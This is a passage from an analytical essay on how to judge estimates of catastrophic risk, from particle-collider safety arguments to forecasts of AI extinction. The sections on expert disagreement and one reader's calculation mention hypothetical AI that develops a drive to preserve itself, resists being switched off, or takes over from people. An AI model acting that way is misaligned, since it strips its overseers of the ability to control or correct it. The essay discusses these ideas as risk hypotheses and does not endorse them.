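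This makes little difference for black holes with an electric charge, because matter slows any charged particle. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) calculated that the Earth would stop the lighter charged black holes that the LHC could make, and the Sun would stop the heavier ones. The Earth and the Sun have survived for billions of years, which is evidence that charged black holes of this kind would not destroy them. Neutral black holes would pass through both bodies, so this evidence does not apply to them.

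Almost all physicists expect a microscopic black hole to disappear within about 10^-27 seconds by emitting Hawking radiation. But as Ellis and colleagues conceded, no experiment had been sensitive enough to find direct evidence of that radiation. Giddings and Mangano therefore supposed that the theory was wrong and that the black holes were stable. They also supposed that the holes could lose their charge, although the process that would remove it relies on much the same physics as Hawking radiation. They then looked for astronomical objects that could stop a fast, neutral black hole and identified white dwarfs, burnt-out stars that pack the mass of the Sun into a body the size of the Earth.

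The LHC could make black holes only if space has extra dimensions that strengthen gravity over very short distances. Beyond some crossover distance, gravity returns to normal. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole trapped in the Earth would grow too slowly to destroy it before the Sun dies. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes from cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs long before they reached their observed ages, several of which exceed a billion years. Since the two ranges overlap, no crossover distance would endanger the Earth while leaving white dwarfs intact. Giddings and Mangano, who made this argument, assumed the fastest possible growth inside the Earth and the slowest inside the star, the assumptions least favourable to their conclusion.

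They also used neutron stars, which are denser still, as a check. Strong magnetic fields keep most cosmic rays away from these stars, so they considered pairs in which a neutron star has an ordinary companion. A cosmic ray could make a neutral black hole in the companion, and the hole would then cross to the neutron star unaffected by the magnetic field. This check is less secure because it depends on what proportion of the most energetic cosmic rays are protons rather than heavier nuclei.

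The main objection came from another physicist, Plaga, whose *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes produced at particle colliders* (2008) argued that black holes might interact with matter more weakly than expected and escape from white dwarfs too. If so, the stars' survival would not be evidence of safety. A reply, *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008), followed the same month. Plaga's objection at least addressed the right step, because a natural analogue is useful only if it resembles the experiment in the respect that makes the experiment dangerous. Here, the analogue had to be able to stop neutral black holes, and on the standard calculation a white dwarf could do this but the Earth could not.

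### Kent and the comfortable margin

Kent complained about the numbers physicists had given for strangelets at RHIC. Arnon Dar, Alvaro de Rújula and Ulrich Heinz had avoided the problem of speed by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space, where some of the products would be slow. Any dangerous strangelets would end up in new stars and blow them up. Because astronomers see few such explosions, the three concluded that the risk of a catastrophe over RHIC's ten years was below 1 in 50 million, and called this "a safe and stringent upper bound".

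Kent multiplied the figure of 1 in 50 million by the six billion people then alive and got 120 deaths. He doubted that any government would authorise a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 people, and he argued that a small chance of killing everyone is at least as bad as a certain loss equal to the expected number of deaths. De Rújula called the multiplication "absurd". But he and his two colleagues had also written that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, which is 50 million ten-year runs. If each run carried a risk of 1 in 50 million, the chance of destroying the Earth at some point would be about 63%.

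The first version of the Brookhaven review made a worse mistake. On cautious assumptions, one of its bounds on the risk was about 1 in 10,000, which the reviewers described as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". In a note added in 2015, Kent guessed at how this had happened. If RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, cosmic rays should have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon would have had almost no chance of surviving. This sounds very reassuring, but if RHIC's risk were 1 in 10,000, the expected number of strangelets would be just one, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. The Moon's survival therefore favours perfect safety over a 1-in-10,000 risk by a likelihood ratio of less than 3 to 1.

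After Kent's criticism, the reviewers removed the reassuring phrases and said they relied mainly on theory. According to Kent, however, the American government had authorised the experiment based partly on the original version, and Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version in April 2003.

Kent was careful not to claim that RHIC was dangerous. A bound is the largest risk consistent with what people have observed, not an estimate of the actual risk, and he accepted that the true risk is exactly zero if current theory is correct. He argued that the bounds, which the physicists had presented as sufficient by themselves, would not have reassured anyone who took them at face value.

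### When the argument itself may be wrong

Wilczek dismissed concerns about black holes in 1999. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that advances in string theory later undermined his assumptions about what accelerators could produce. This did not make RHIC dangerous, but it shows that an expert's good argument for safety can rest on a mistake.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to allow for this. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound. A report that puts the risk at one in a billion gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe *if* its argument is sound. There are two ways for the catastrophe to happen, one with a sound argument and one with a flawed argument, so the full probability is the sum of both:

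P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in a thousand. The first term is 0.000000001 × 0.999, or just under one in a billion. The second is 0.001 × 0.001, which is one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the figure in the report.

Almost all of that total comes from the second term, so a smaller first term would hardly change it. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano once said at a conference that the probability of a black-hole disaster at the LHC was less than 1 in 10^40. His figure and the one in a billion give practically the same answer when put into the formula.

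Ord and colleagues give two reasons to think about whether one in a thousand is a fair guess for the chance that an argument is flawed. They cite a study of biomedical papers which estimated that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also counted about 30 steps in Dar, de Rújula and Heinz's calculation. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the calculation would have a 0.3% chance of containing at least one error.

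The other number, the risk of disaster if the safety argument is flawed, is much harder to defend. A flaw in the argument is not in itself a reason to expect disaster. Jaffe and colleagues said that the odd assumptions that would invalidate the Moon argument don't make a dangerous strangelet any more likely. If the risk given a flaw were also one in a billion, the total would stay at one in a billion.

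Ord and colleagues admit that nobody has much idea how likely a disaster would be if the safety argument were flawed, so they ask how low that probability would have to be. If society would accept no more than 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, then the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They think it overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument. A physicist might reply that destroying a planet takes a long chain of unlikely events, and that this is a substantive argument. The formula doesn't settle that dispute, but it shows that the dispute matters far more than making the original estimate a billion times smaller.

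One remedy is to use several arguments that don't share the same weak point, as Giddings and Mangano's paper does. If black holes fail to evaporate, they should still carry a charge and stop in the Earth or the Sun. If they lose the charge, observations of white dwarfs rule out the dangerous ones. The first two arguments are not fully independent, since they rely on related quantum physics, but the white dwarf argument would hold even if both failed.

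The correction also applies to people who are nearly certain of disaster. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone's argument makes extinction by AI 99% likely, but there is a 20% chance that the argument is flawed, in which case the risk would be 10%. The total risk falls to 81%. If a sceptic's argument makes extinction impossible, the same chance of a flaw and the same 10% risk raise the total from zero to 2%. A person who starts near 10% will usually move much less, because the possibility of error changes extreme estimates the most.

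### What survivors can learn from surviving

The collider arguments had another gap. Anyone able to check the record will find that their world has survived, however dangerous it has been. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, observed that the Earth's long survival therefore does not show that planet-destroying events are rare. A typical region of space might last only 10,000 years before something sterilises it, and ours might have been extremely lucky.

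Astronomers can avoid much of this problem by looking at objects whose destruction would have left us alive. Mercury and Neptune have not collapsed into black holes, and there are many very old stars. The exception is vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Nobody could see it happen elsewhere first, because the light from it would arrive at the same time as the destruction.

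Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age to limit how often such catastrophes could occur. Our planet formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. If catastrophes were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a catastrophe reached their region. With an average of one catastrophe every 1.1 billion years, only about one observer in a thousand would live on a planet that formed as late as ours. So they put the rate at no more than about one per billion years. The Brookhaven review had suggested that nature triggers such events at least a thousand times as often as a collider would, which lowered the limit for accelerators to one in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues note that RHIC had been running for five years before anyone closed this gap in the safety argument.

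The bound does not cover dangers that appear only once people have developed a technology. Tegmark and Bostrom give nuclear weapons, engineered microorganisms and nanotechnology as examples. Old planets provide no evidence about the dangers of AI either.

*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković 2007) applied the same reasoning to disasters that sometimes leave survivors. Suppose a certain kind of catastrophe strikes 50 of 100 Earth-like planets, and nine times out of ten it prevents intelligent life from ever appearing. Then 50 planets escape, 5 recover, and 55 end up with geologists. Only 5 of those 55, or 9%, have traces of the catastrophe for geologists to find, though it struck 50% of planets. Geologists who trusted their own records would underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom later named this missing part of the record the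 "anthropic shadow".

Critics, including the philosopher Teruji Thomas in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), deny that the shadow biases our estimates. An older example from the philosopher John Leslie shows why someone might agree. A prisoner faces fifty expert marksmen, they all fire, and he survives. He could never have observed his own death, but it would be odd for him to dismiss his survival as unsurprising for that reason, because it gives him good reason to think they meant to miss.

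The two sides of the disagreement reach different results for the 100 planets. Suppose a geologist with a clean record is comparing the dangerous world with a safe one where the catastrophe never happens. All 100 planets would have geologists with clean records in the safe world, but only 50 would in the dangerous one. If she counts her own existence as part of the evidence, as the prisoner does, her record favours safety by 2 to 1. If she takes her existence for granted, she compares only planets that have geologists. The record is clean on 100% of those planets in the safe world and 91% (50 out of 55) in the dangerous one, so the ratio is just 1.1 to 1. If the catastrophe were always fatal, the ratio would be exactly 1 to 1, and her clean record would not be evidence for either world.

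It is still an open question whether survival through the deep past is evidence that the risks were low, because the geologist studying that past would never have existed if things had gone badly. The prisoner facing a firing squad, by contrast, was already alive when the marksmen took aim. The next ten years look more like the prisoner's case, so survival to 2036 would be slight evidence against the warnings about AI. It would still be a poor basis for policy, and smaller accidents that leave witnesses are much more informative.

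### Theory, analogy and the opposite analogy

Theoretical argument works best when well-tested laws govern every step. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Emil Konopinski and two colleagues concluded from established physics that it was unreasonable to expect a self-sustaining reaction, and Kent regards their analysis as convincing. He is less impressed by the figure of three in a million that Arthur Compton, a leader of the bomb project, reportedly gave an interviewer in 1959. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the question, suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head".

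But designers at the same laboratory predicted that the Castle Bravo test of 1954 would yield 4 to 8 megatons, and it yielded 15. Ord and colleagues recount that the prediction left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers made this mistake even though they knew the theory and knew the stakes were high. Theoretical arguments about AI have a weaker basis, since nobody has laws of machine motivation comparable to the physics of nuclear reactions.

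An analogy can provide evidence when the same mechanism operates in both systems. Physicists cannot study Hawking radiation from a black hole in a laboratory, but some fluids can have a region from which sound cannot escape, and equations like those for black holes describe it. Giddings and Mangano report that such models exhibit a precise counterpart of the Hawking effect and take this as support for the theory. The fluid is useful because it shares this mathematics with black holes, so a whirlpool that only looked like a black hole would not help.

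When the mechanism is in doubt, a useful test is whether an equally good analogy supports the opposite conclusion. Ord and colleagues apply a version of this test to an objection to their own work, which is that if no safety argument is ever perfect, we must worry that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. They answer that nobody can suggest how it would, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two fears cancel out.

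Many popular analogies for AI cancel out in much the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that forecasters have compared it with the extinction of animal species and with the industrial revolution. People who think of species that died out when humans arrived will expect the worst, while people who think of the industrial revolution will expect upheaval followed by a larger and richer population. Neither comparison is evidence about whether people would keep control of a machine cleverer than themselves.

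The argument over AI training is similar. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, while Barnett and colleagues compare it to bringing up a child. Barnett and colleagues at least base their analogy on a mechanism that researchers can investigate, the direct adjustment of a model's internal numbers. But direct adjustment does not guarantee that a model ends up with the motives its developers wanted. Until somebody shows that it usually produces those motives, the two analogies together should barely change a listener's view.

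## Judging probability estimates of catastrophe

Anyone who hears that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone can ask what event the number covers and by what date, who estimated it and how, how well that person has forecast before, and how much other informed people disagree. A weather service can answer all of these questions about its forecast of rain tomorrow. The answers are much poorer for estimates of AI extinction, and journalists often leave out even the event and the date.

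### What the number refers to

Evan Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans "within the next decade" at more than 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes him correctly but a few lines later changes the deadline to "by 2030" while keeping the 10% figure. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, only about 4% would fall before the end of 2030. Hubinger's estimate for that period should be even lower, because he is worried about systems that nobody has built yet. The Canadian newspaper article *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité* attributes the 10% to Jacob Coxon instead. In the post that Fortune (2026) quotes, Coxon wrote "by the end of the decade" but gave no percentage.

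Estimates also differ in what event they describe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Shendruk defines p(doom) as the probability of human extinction but lists Amodei at 10–25%.

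Defining a forecasting question precisely can make the answer less useful for policy. On the forecasting site Metaculus, more than 1,300 people together gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. In their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the 96% because the question defines parity by graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, but they don't think such exams are very useful to a government.

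Small changes in wording can greatly change people's estimates. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes a survey of AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts published in September 2026. The researchers gave 2042 when asked when machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when asked when machines could take over every occupation. In another study, the public's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when given as odds ("1 in so many") than as percentages, according to a reader's comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. An employee of the institute replied that wording probably affects experts and practised forecasters less. That is probably true, but even a much smaller effect could matter.

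### Three ways to arrive at a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic, and that all three fail for AI extinction.

A forecaster can reason inductively, from past cases. A car insurer looks at the accidents of similar drivers in the same city. Nobody can say exactly which drivers count as similar, but the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. Comparable cases are harder to choose in politics. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasters, has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015 but could be classed with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced currency conversions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that uniqueness is a matter of degree, but they consider AI extinction far more unusual than Tetlock's hardest cases. No past event that forecasters have proposed as a comparison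 shows whether anybody can build a superintelligence or would lose control of one.

Deduction works from a model of how the event comes about. In a Conan Doyle story, Sherlock Holmes says he has exactly a two-thirds chance of catching a suspect that night. He can be exact because he knows the suspect is methodically searching six busts of Napoleon for a jewel hidden in one of them. Asteroid forecasts rest partly on this kind of reasoning, but nobody has a comparable model of technical progress and government.

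That leaves subjective probability, a number based on the forecaster's judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor call such estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers". They say judgment still has to draw on past cases or on theory, and that calling the result subjective only excuses the forecaster from explaining how they reached it. Allowing for errors in one's model, as Ord and colleagues recommend, does not help either, because the forecaster has to guess the probability that the model is wrong, which no model can supply.

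This argument is a strong case against anyone who claims to have calculated that the risk is 10% rather than 1%. It is less clear that the argument makes all estimates equally bad. Some people can judge probabilities better than others even without a formula, and one way to identify them is to collect forecasts and check them against what happens.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 169 forecasters, including 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who are people with unusually good records of predicting events up to about two years ahead. The participants forecast threats from AI, nuclear war and disease, exchanged arguments in teams, and could earn bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and for predicting what other participants would say.

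The AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction caused by AI before 2100 was 3%. A quarter of them gave 0.25% or less and a quarter gave 12% or more. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them gave 1% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that the experts' upper quartile was at least 100 times the superforecasters' lower quartile. They give only a minimum because the lower quartile was too close to zero to read off the institute's chart.

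Months of argument barely narrowed the gap between participants' estimates. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing the evidence as Bayes' rule requires. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when a wrong forecast won't embarrass them for decades. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only about the distant future and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

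Participants who commented on the institute's announcement gave more mundane explanations. One spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time they had forgotten the details. Another commenter reported that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The tournament is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that argument can't change minds. The two groups also tended to disagree about risks other than AI. Participants who gave high estimates for AI usually gave high ones for nuclear weapons and engineered diseases too, which suggests that each estimate partly reflects how dangerous the person thinks the world is in general.

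FRI tried again with a smaller group of 22 people who disagreed about AI. It asked them to look for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds most. The worried side put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasters' answers with what happened.

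AI progressed faster than almost anyone expected. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and experts 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, including that one, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened and experts gave 24.6%. Experts gave each result between 2 and 4 times the probability that superforecasters did. These four likelihood ratios should not be multiplied together, which would give about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, because the same burst of progress drove all four results. They amount to little more than one piece of evidence, and it concerns how capable AI would become, which is only part of what determines whether it causes a catastrophe.

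Superforecasters and specialists did almost equally well across all the settled questions in this tournament. Trained forecasters had beaten specialists in earlier research, so Narayanan and Kapoor had advised readers who wanted to trust any of these figures to prefer the superforecasters'. Both groups easily beat members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that assumes nothing will change. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy considerably.

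FRI found practically no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of the long-term risks, so this result doesn't help readers decide whom to believe about extinction. The next large batch of questions comes due in 2030.

### What a track record can reveal

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that asking more questions wouldn't solve this. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event and states it. Forecaster G knows it too, but never goes below 1%, so G says 1% for an event whose real chance is one in a million. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take before F had a 95% chance of outscoring G.

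The number of forecasts needed depends on how they are scored. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that it takes about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score.

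Those figures assume that F and G answer different questions. Most of the difference between their scores is then luck, because one of them may have drawn easier questions. If both answer the same questions, that luck cancels out and the figures fall a long way. The following calculation, which is not in the essay, shows how far.

Call G's floor ε, so that here ε = 0.01, and call the true probability of an event p. The forecasters differ only when p is below ε. If such an event happens, F scores worse than G by ln(ε/p). If it doesn't happen, F scores better by roughly ε − p. F's average lead on a question with probability p is therefore about

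(ε − p) − p ln(ε/p)

Adding this up over p from 0 to ε gives ε²/2 − ε²/4 = ε²/4, which is F's average lead per question, including the many questions on which they agree. The variance of the lead comes almost entirely from the few times an unlikely event happens. It equals the sum of p[ln(ε/p)]² over the same range, which is also ε²/4, so the standard deviation is ε/2.

After N questions, F's expected lead is Nε²/4 and its standard deviation is √N × ε/2. For a 95% chance that F is ahead, the first must be about 1.645 times the second:

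N = 4 × 1.645²/ε² ≈ 10.8/ε²

With a floor of 1%, N is about 108,000. With the Brier score, the average lead is ε³/3 and the variance is ε⁴/3, so N = 3 × 1.645²/ε², or about 81,000. The required N is now of order 1/ε², compared with Narayanan and Kapoor's 1/ε⁴ and 1/ε⁶.

A hundred thousand questions is still too many for one person, who would need almost 300 years to answer them at one a day. Of those 108,000 questions, only about 1,080 would concern events with a true probability below 1%, and the verdict on F and G would depend on the five or so of those events that happened.

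For some subjects, overestimation of rare events can be detected with far fewer questions. Nearly all of the 108,000 questions don't help distinguish F from G, because the two agree on them. An organiser could instead ask only about events with a one-in-a-million chance, and 300 questions would be enough. A forecaster who gives each event a 1% chance implies only a 5% chance that none of the 300 will happen, so if none does, that forecaster looks badly calibrated. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they call systematic overestimation of rare events "empirically undetectable". But the test needs 300 similar events, and there are no events similar to AI extinction, so their objection about the missing reference class is stronger than their argument about scoring.

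They also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens receives an infinite penalty, so reporting the high end of one's range seems prudent. But forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the average of their range. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.01% should report about 5%. That is the correct chance of disaster given those beliefs, though it may sound inflated because half of the person's confidence lies near zero.

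### Forecasters who predict each other

Researchers cannot wait until 2100 to reward accurate forecasts, so they have developed reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts. It has worked as well as ordinary scoring on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies.

Suppose two people in separate rooms look at a photograph of the same jar of sweets and guess how many it holds. Each wins money if their guesses match. If they can see the sweets, each does best to count carefully and trust the other to do the same. If the jar is opaque, both may say 100 because it is a round number.

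So the method assumes that more effort brings people closer to the truth and that they have no easier way to guess what the others will say. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt both assumptions in the case of AI extinction. There is little evidence to work on, and now that the tournament has published its medians, a future participant can start from 3% or 0.38% and adjust slightly, which would make the estimates converge without anyone having learned anything.

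In the 2022 tournament, the people who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe from every source. This is weak evidence that better forecasters worry less, because people often assume that others think as they do, and an unworried person who assumes this will predict a mostly unworried group well. There is also weak evidence in the other direction. One commenter on the results noted that several forecasters who had done outstandingly well in a separate competition gave higher AI risks than the average superforecaster, but admitted that this was only a handful of people.

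### Who gives the estimates

The AI Impacts survey has a much larger sample than the tournament. In December 2024, its organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at leading venues. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake. Respondents were asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and their mean was 18.3%. According to Portfolio, about half of respondents gave at least 10%, and about a quarter gave at least 25%.

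The survey's median of 10% can't be compared directly with the tournament's 3%, because the survey question also covers people losing power without dying. Smaller polls show the same spread of opinion. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable loss of control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg said 60–80%, others thought the risk was low, and a third group said nobody knows enough to say.

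The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a new project involving Tetlock, has AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI disasters of many sizes, starting with the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, likes the idea because people can check the forecasts of smaller losses. The forecasters put the chance of about a billion deaths at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050.

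All these figures depend on who answers, and Narayanan and Kapoor list reasons to suspect that they are too high. People often go into AI research because they believe AI can change the world, which makes it easier to believe that AI might also end it. Within the AI safety community, a high p(doom) can be a sign of commitment. Hobby forecasters overlap with effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing the most good, in which many people worry about AI. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruist meeting, compared with 9% of its superforecasters.

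Narayanan and Kapoor leave out reasons for underestimation because they think people who want to restrict AI must justify their own numbers first. Whatever that implies for policy, anyone who wants to know the actual risk needs to consider reasons for both overestimation and underestimation. A reader of their essay observed that vegans rarely become factory farmers. Similarly, the people most frightened of AI may refuse to build it, which would leave calmer people to answer surveys of AI researchers. The AI Impacts organisers think their sample probably under-represents staff at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less. The superforecasters, who gave the lowest risk estimates, were also the most surprised by AI's progress.

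Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, found American voters more worried than experts about existential risks from AI, but could not tell which group was wrong. Experts may play down dangers that they are helping to create, and vivid stories may frighten voters. It is hard to find out when so few experts take part. Of the 8,000 researchers offered 50 dollars for ten minutes, 120 accepted.

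Taking a median or average of people's estimates helps if their errors are independent, because high guesses offset low ones, but it doesn't correct an error they share. The surveys do show that the worry extends well beyond a few outspoken employees.

### Why AI experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examined the beliefs behind such probability estimates. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 took part. They rated how familiar they were with various technical ideas and how much they agreed with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

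Their answers fell into two clusters. People in one see AI as a controllable tool and tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch them off, and that others exaggerate the danger. People in the other see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. The disagreement is therefore partly about what AI is, which may be why comparing probability estimates settles so little. But the clusters overlap more than the public debate suggests. While 43% agreed that people generally overstate catastrophic risks, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so some must have agreed with both.

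Field also found that 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew little more than the name. The term refers to the idea that agents with very different aims will seek some of the same means to achieve them, such as staying switched on. People who knew the idea well were less likely to think that others overstate the risks, and Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not having read the arguments.

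That is possible, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Causation may also run the other way, because people who worry about AI have a reason to read about it. About 9% of the sample were safety researchers, who know the vocabulary from their work. The most worried participants were also slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning, so a sceptic could accuse them of ignorance in return.

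Field's own experiment fits poorly with his explanation. He randomly gave each participant one of four passages. In one, Stuart Russell, the author of a leading AI textbook, explained the fear that AI will pursue the wrong goals. In another, Bill Joy, a computer scientist, warned mainly about other technologies. In the third, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described a vivid near-future scenario. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Participants then rated the same statements again. Concern rose slightly, but Field could not show that the passages had any effect.

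If ignorance of the arguments were the main obstacle, reading one should have helped at least a little. But only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each passage, so the study could easily have missed a small shift. One short text may also be too little to change a settled view of the world. The 2022 tournament, in which participants were paid to argue over four months, is better evidence that such views are hard to change.

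### Refusing to give a number

Forecasts of unique events can be tested as a group. Every election is unique, but one can still check whether candidates to whom a forecaster gives a 70% chance win about seven times in ten. It is therefore hard to maintain, as some critics would, that a unique event cannot have a probability at all. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree that it can. They object to forecasts of AI extinction because nobody can show that such forecasts are reliable, and they accept that this could change.

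Readers who commented in AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that carried the 2024 essay, raised a different objection, that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is small. Yet the essay ends by saying that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase the danger, which is a confident forecast of the kind that Narayanan and Kapoor call unreliable. They did not argue for it until *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they say that policies to keep powerful AI in few hands would tend to make the risks worse.

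Another reader argued that governments cannot avoid estimating, because they have to choose between precautions and any choice reflects a view about what is likely. A householder who can easily afford 100 dollars to insure against a 10,000-dollar loss, and declines, acts as if the chance of the loss were below about 1%, though the choice doesn't reveal an exact estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor have made a rough estimate themselves. When Lina Khan, then a senior American regulator, called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, they wrote that an optimist's figure should be about a thousand times lower, which would be 0.015%.

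One reader showed how he calculated his estimate. He gave a 95% chance that people will ever build human-level AI and then, each time assuming the earlier steps, 65% that they build powerful agents before alignment becomes easy, 20% that alignment fails, 50% that a hostile AI is able to take over, and 15% that no friendly AI stops it. The product is just under 1%. He then lowered his estimate because he distrusts predictions that resemble those of doomsday cults.

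None of his five numbers has a better basis than Hubinger's one, but they are easier to argue about. Raising the first to 100% would hardly change the result, whereas raising the last from 15% to 60% would take it to nearly 4%. Somebody who wants to change his mind should therefore talk about whether friendly AI could stop a hostile one. A critic replied that many routes lead to disaster and that the estimate counted only one. That is a fair objection to any estimate of this kind, since each further route adds to the total, and the next step for him is to estimate the other routes.

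### Hubinger's ten per cent

The newsletter Big Technology answered Hubinger by calling the risk "completely unquantifiable". That is true if it means that nobody can derive the number. Harford reports that even Geoffrey Hinton, who defended Hubinger's figure to the BBC, said in the same interview that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Hinton has also told CNN that anyone who offers such a figure is making a wild guess. But the claim is false if it means that every number is as good as any other, since hardly anyone who has studied the question would find 0.0001% as sensible as the 99.99% given by Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher.

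Hubinger's figure meets some of the tests, since he named an event and a period and said the opinion was his own. But his post gave no calculation, he has no record of forecasting comparable events, and other informed people give estimates that range from a hundred or more times lower than his to nearly ten times higher. Axios suggests that inside a laboratory "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while everyone else hears it as they would if an aircraft maker said it about a plane. An interviewer could find out which he meant by asking whether 1% would surprise him, and what his estimate would be if the companies stopped trying to build self-improving AI.

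How much the estimate should change a listener's mind depends on what that person already knew. Hinton, Amodei and Elon Musk had published similar figures long before, so people who knew of those figures learned almost nothing from another one. A listener who had thought that no serious researcher believed AI could cause a catastrophe learned more about what researchers believe than about AI itself.

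Even a perfect forecast could leave a government poorly informed. Harford retells the story of a mainframe manufacturer whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never asked whether people would get it from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. A minister who learned that the true risk was exactly 10% would still not know which systems to worry about or what would make them safer. Hubinger's probability estimate is less useful to that minister than his remark that Anthropic had no plan for aligning a superintelligence, because an inspector can ask the company to produce one.

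## Setting how much evidence a policy needs

An inspector can ask Anthropic for its plan only if a law gives her that power. Legislators considering such a law have to decide how strong the evidence of danger must be, and which side should lose if the evidence stays as thin as it is now.

The philosopher Huw Price thinks anyone who dismisses a warning of extinction should have to show that the danger is extremely unlikely, because wrongly dismissing it could lead to eight billion deaths. The more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price hopes the title of his essay on this principle, *Big Bang, Low Bar*, will become as familiar a slogan as "correlation is not causation". He had noticed well-qualified people forgetting the principle in public, including the editors of *Nature*, who wanted less talk of an AI doomsday.

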